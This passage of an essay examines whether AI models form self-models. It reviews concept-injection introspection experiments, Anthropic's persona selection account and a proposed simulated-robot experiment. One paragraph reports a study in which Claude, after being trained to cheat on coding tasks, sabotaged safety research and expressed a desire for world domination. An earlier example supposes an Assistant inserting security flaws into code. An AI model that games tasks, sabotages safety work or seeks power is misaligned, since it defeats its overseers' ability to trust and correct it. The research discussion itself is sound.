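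Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the test, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time when Lindsey used the layer and strength that worked best. The standard Claude models never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions it would normally answer no. When Lindsey injected random numbers instead of a concept, he had to make the injection much stronger, and the model still noticed only 9 times out of 100.

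These controls make it unlikely that Opus 4.1 was just guessing or agreeing. But the success rate is low, and it was measured on 2025 models, so we can't infer from it what current models can do. Lindsey also warns that only the detection and the name of the concept are verified. Other details, such as a model's description of a thought as feeling intrusive, may be invented.

Another of Lindsey's experiments, which resembles the choice-blindness studies, tested a small part of owning one's choices, namely keeping track of which outputs one intended. He put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into Opus 4.1's answer and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. But if he had also injected the concept of bread into its activations before the word appeared, it tended to accept the word as its own. The model therefore seems to judge what it meant to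 say partly by its earlier activations, whereas many volunteers who received the wrong photograph judged their choice by the photograph.

### What replications found

Some apparent successes in smaller models only reflect a tendency to say yes. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested this by injecting concepts while asking questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. In small models, the injection increased the chance of a "yes" to these questions as much as to the question about an injected thought, so the models were not reporting anything about themselves. This doesn't explain Lindsey's result, since his similar control on Opus 4.1 found no such tendency.

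*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) also found the yes-or-no version of the test unreliable. In another version, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, had to identify which of ten sentences the researchers had disturbed, a task where a general tendency to say yes cannot help. The model did far better than the 10 per cent expected by chance, but only when the disturbance was in its early layers. *Latent Introspection* (2026) addressed another worry, that the injection might be pushing the answer directly. The researchers injected a concept while a model with about 32 billion parameters read the first message, then removed the injection before asking about it. The model's answer probabilities still showed signs that it had registered the change.

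Models may also be able to do more than they normally report. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Rivera and Africa trained a model specifically to detect injections, and it caught 95.5 per cent of them with no false alarms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that introspection and refusal work against each other in many current models, so teaching a model to decline requests may also make it deny noticing anything.

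But a model that detects an anomaly may not be able to identify it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* describes work by Lederman and Mahowald in which models could detect that something had happened but often guessed a common word instead of the injected concept. A more basic problem is that models may not recognize that the anomaly is internal. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites evidence that they cannot reliably distinguish a change to their internal states from a change to the text they are reading.

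This matters because a self-model has to represent something as belonging to the agent, as when robot 17 attributes a misread sign to its own dirty lens. The injection tests are good evidence that some language models register disturbances in their own processing, but much weaker evidence that the models represent those disturbances as their own.

### A character learned from human writing

Language models often talk as if they had a human self-concept. One Claude model told Anthropic employees that it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* (2026) offers an explanation. To predict stories, interviews and arguments, a language model has to learn the behavior of many kinds of characters. Developers then have it continue conversations between a user and an "Assistant", and further training refines the Assistant character.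 People who use the system are therefore mostly talking to a character, much as readers of the novel written by Dennett's machine would get to know Gilbert.

On this account, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to the Assistant being conscientious and 0.1 to its being malicious. A conscientious character would slip a security flaw into someone's code 1 per cent of the time, and a malicious one 30 per cent. After training on one such flaw, the probability that the Assistant is malicious becomes

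$$\frac{0.1\times0.3}{0.1\times0.3+0.9\times0.01}\approx0.77$$

If the user had asked for flawed code, perhaps for a security lesson, both characters would provide it equally often, so the probability would stay at 0.1.

This account fits a surprising result. When Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, Claude also began to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. It did not express that desire when Anthropic explicitly asked it to cheat in the training instructions. The account could also explain Betley and colleagues' results, because a model that has inferred it is playing a gambler can describe the gambler without examining itself.

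Studies of networks' activations support the account too. Anthropic cites work by Lu and colleagues, who found an activation pattern that tracks how much a model is behaving as the Assistant. The same pattern exists before assistant training, when it represents helpful, professional human characters. Tice and colleagues trained models on more descriptions of well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems, and the resulting assistants behaved better or worse accordingly. This is strong evidence that a model's training text helps form the character it later plays. Anthropic warns, however, that representations learned from human text may be the easiest ones for researchers to interpret.

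The Assistant character may not account for everything the system does. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user was about to flip a coin. Heads would lead to a task the model tends to prefer, and tails to one it tends to avoid. Although the model was continuing the user's words rather than the Assistant's, it gave heads a probability of 88 per cent and tails 1 per cent. Before assistant training, the underlying model usually gave each about 50 per cent. The Assistant's preferences may have affected how the model continued the user's words, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own. Anthropic leaves both possibilities open and says that longer training could make future systems less like characters from human writing.

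### What this implies about other optimizers

If the persona account is broadly right, we can learn little about optimizers in general from how a language model talks about its character, its past or its moral worth, because it learned to talk that way from text people wrote. Such talk does show that a machine can reproduce much of the human self-concept without a human brain, but this is compatible with Byrnes's view that brains originally produced the concept. The injection tests are limited in a similar way, because models with no assistant training did not succeed in Lindsey's version, and all the models had been trained on people's descriptions of their own thoughts.

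The four-legged robot avoids this problem, so it is better evidence that acting and sensing can be enough to produce a self-model. But it is not evidence for or against machines forming moral self-concepts, because the researchers limited its self-model to an arrangement of limbs, which could not represent pride or shame. AlphaZero could perhaps have represented more, but it never made promises or had companions it could let down.

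### An experiment that would separate the positions

A more informative experiment would train agents from scratch in a simulated world, without human text or examples of human behaviour. The agents could be delivery robots with internal models flexible enough to represent almost anything. In some versions of the world, planning would drain their batteries and accidents could damage their computers. In others, the robots would remember one another's conduct and refuse to help those that broke promises. Researchers would then look for self-representations in the robots' networks and remove them to see what changed.

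A moral self-concept would be hard to recognize in an agent that cannot talk. A representation that separates the agent's own broken promises from everyone else's and affects what it does next would be better evidence than keeping a promise in secret, which could be a habit. Researchers could alter this representation so that the agent registered a promise it had kept as one it had broken. If it then tried harder to help others in unrelated tasks, even when none of them could find out, it would be treating its past conduct somewhat as a person who feels guilty does.

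| Position | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| An optimizer needs no self-image | Agents deliver as well as before without their self-models, even in the dangerous world |
| An embedded optimizer must model itself | Removing self-models does little harm in the safe world but causes failures in the dangerous one |
| Agency consists in maintaining a self | Agents that must repair and charge themselves learn to plan and adapt, while those that others maintain do not |
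| The self-concept is a product of human brains | Self-models appear, but moral self-concepts do not, unless the designers add something like the human drive for approval |

Someone who holds the view about maintaining a self could reject its row by saying that a well-maintained robot is not an agent, however well it delivers. But that would reopen the dispute about the word "agent", which no experiment could settle.

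The last row's result would be most informative if moral self-concepts appeared. If agents with only a reputation to protect came to treat their own secret failures as a reason to behave better, that would be strong evidence that a moral self-concept can come from living among others who keep track of their behavior, without a human brain or human writing. If they did not, the simulated world might just have been too simple. Researchers could make the test fairer by giving some agents a built-in reward for approval. If only those agents developed a moral self-concept, that would show the world was rich enough to produce one, and its absence in the others would support Byrnes.
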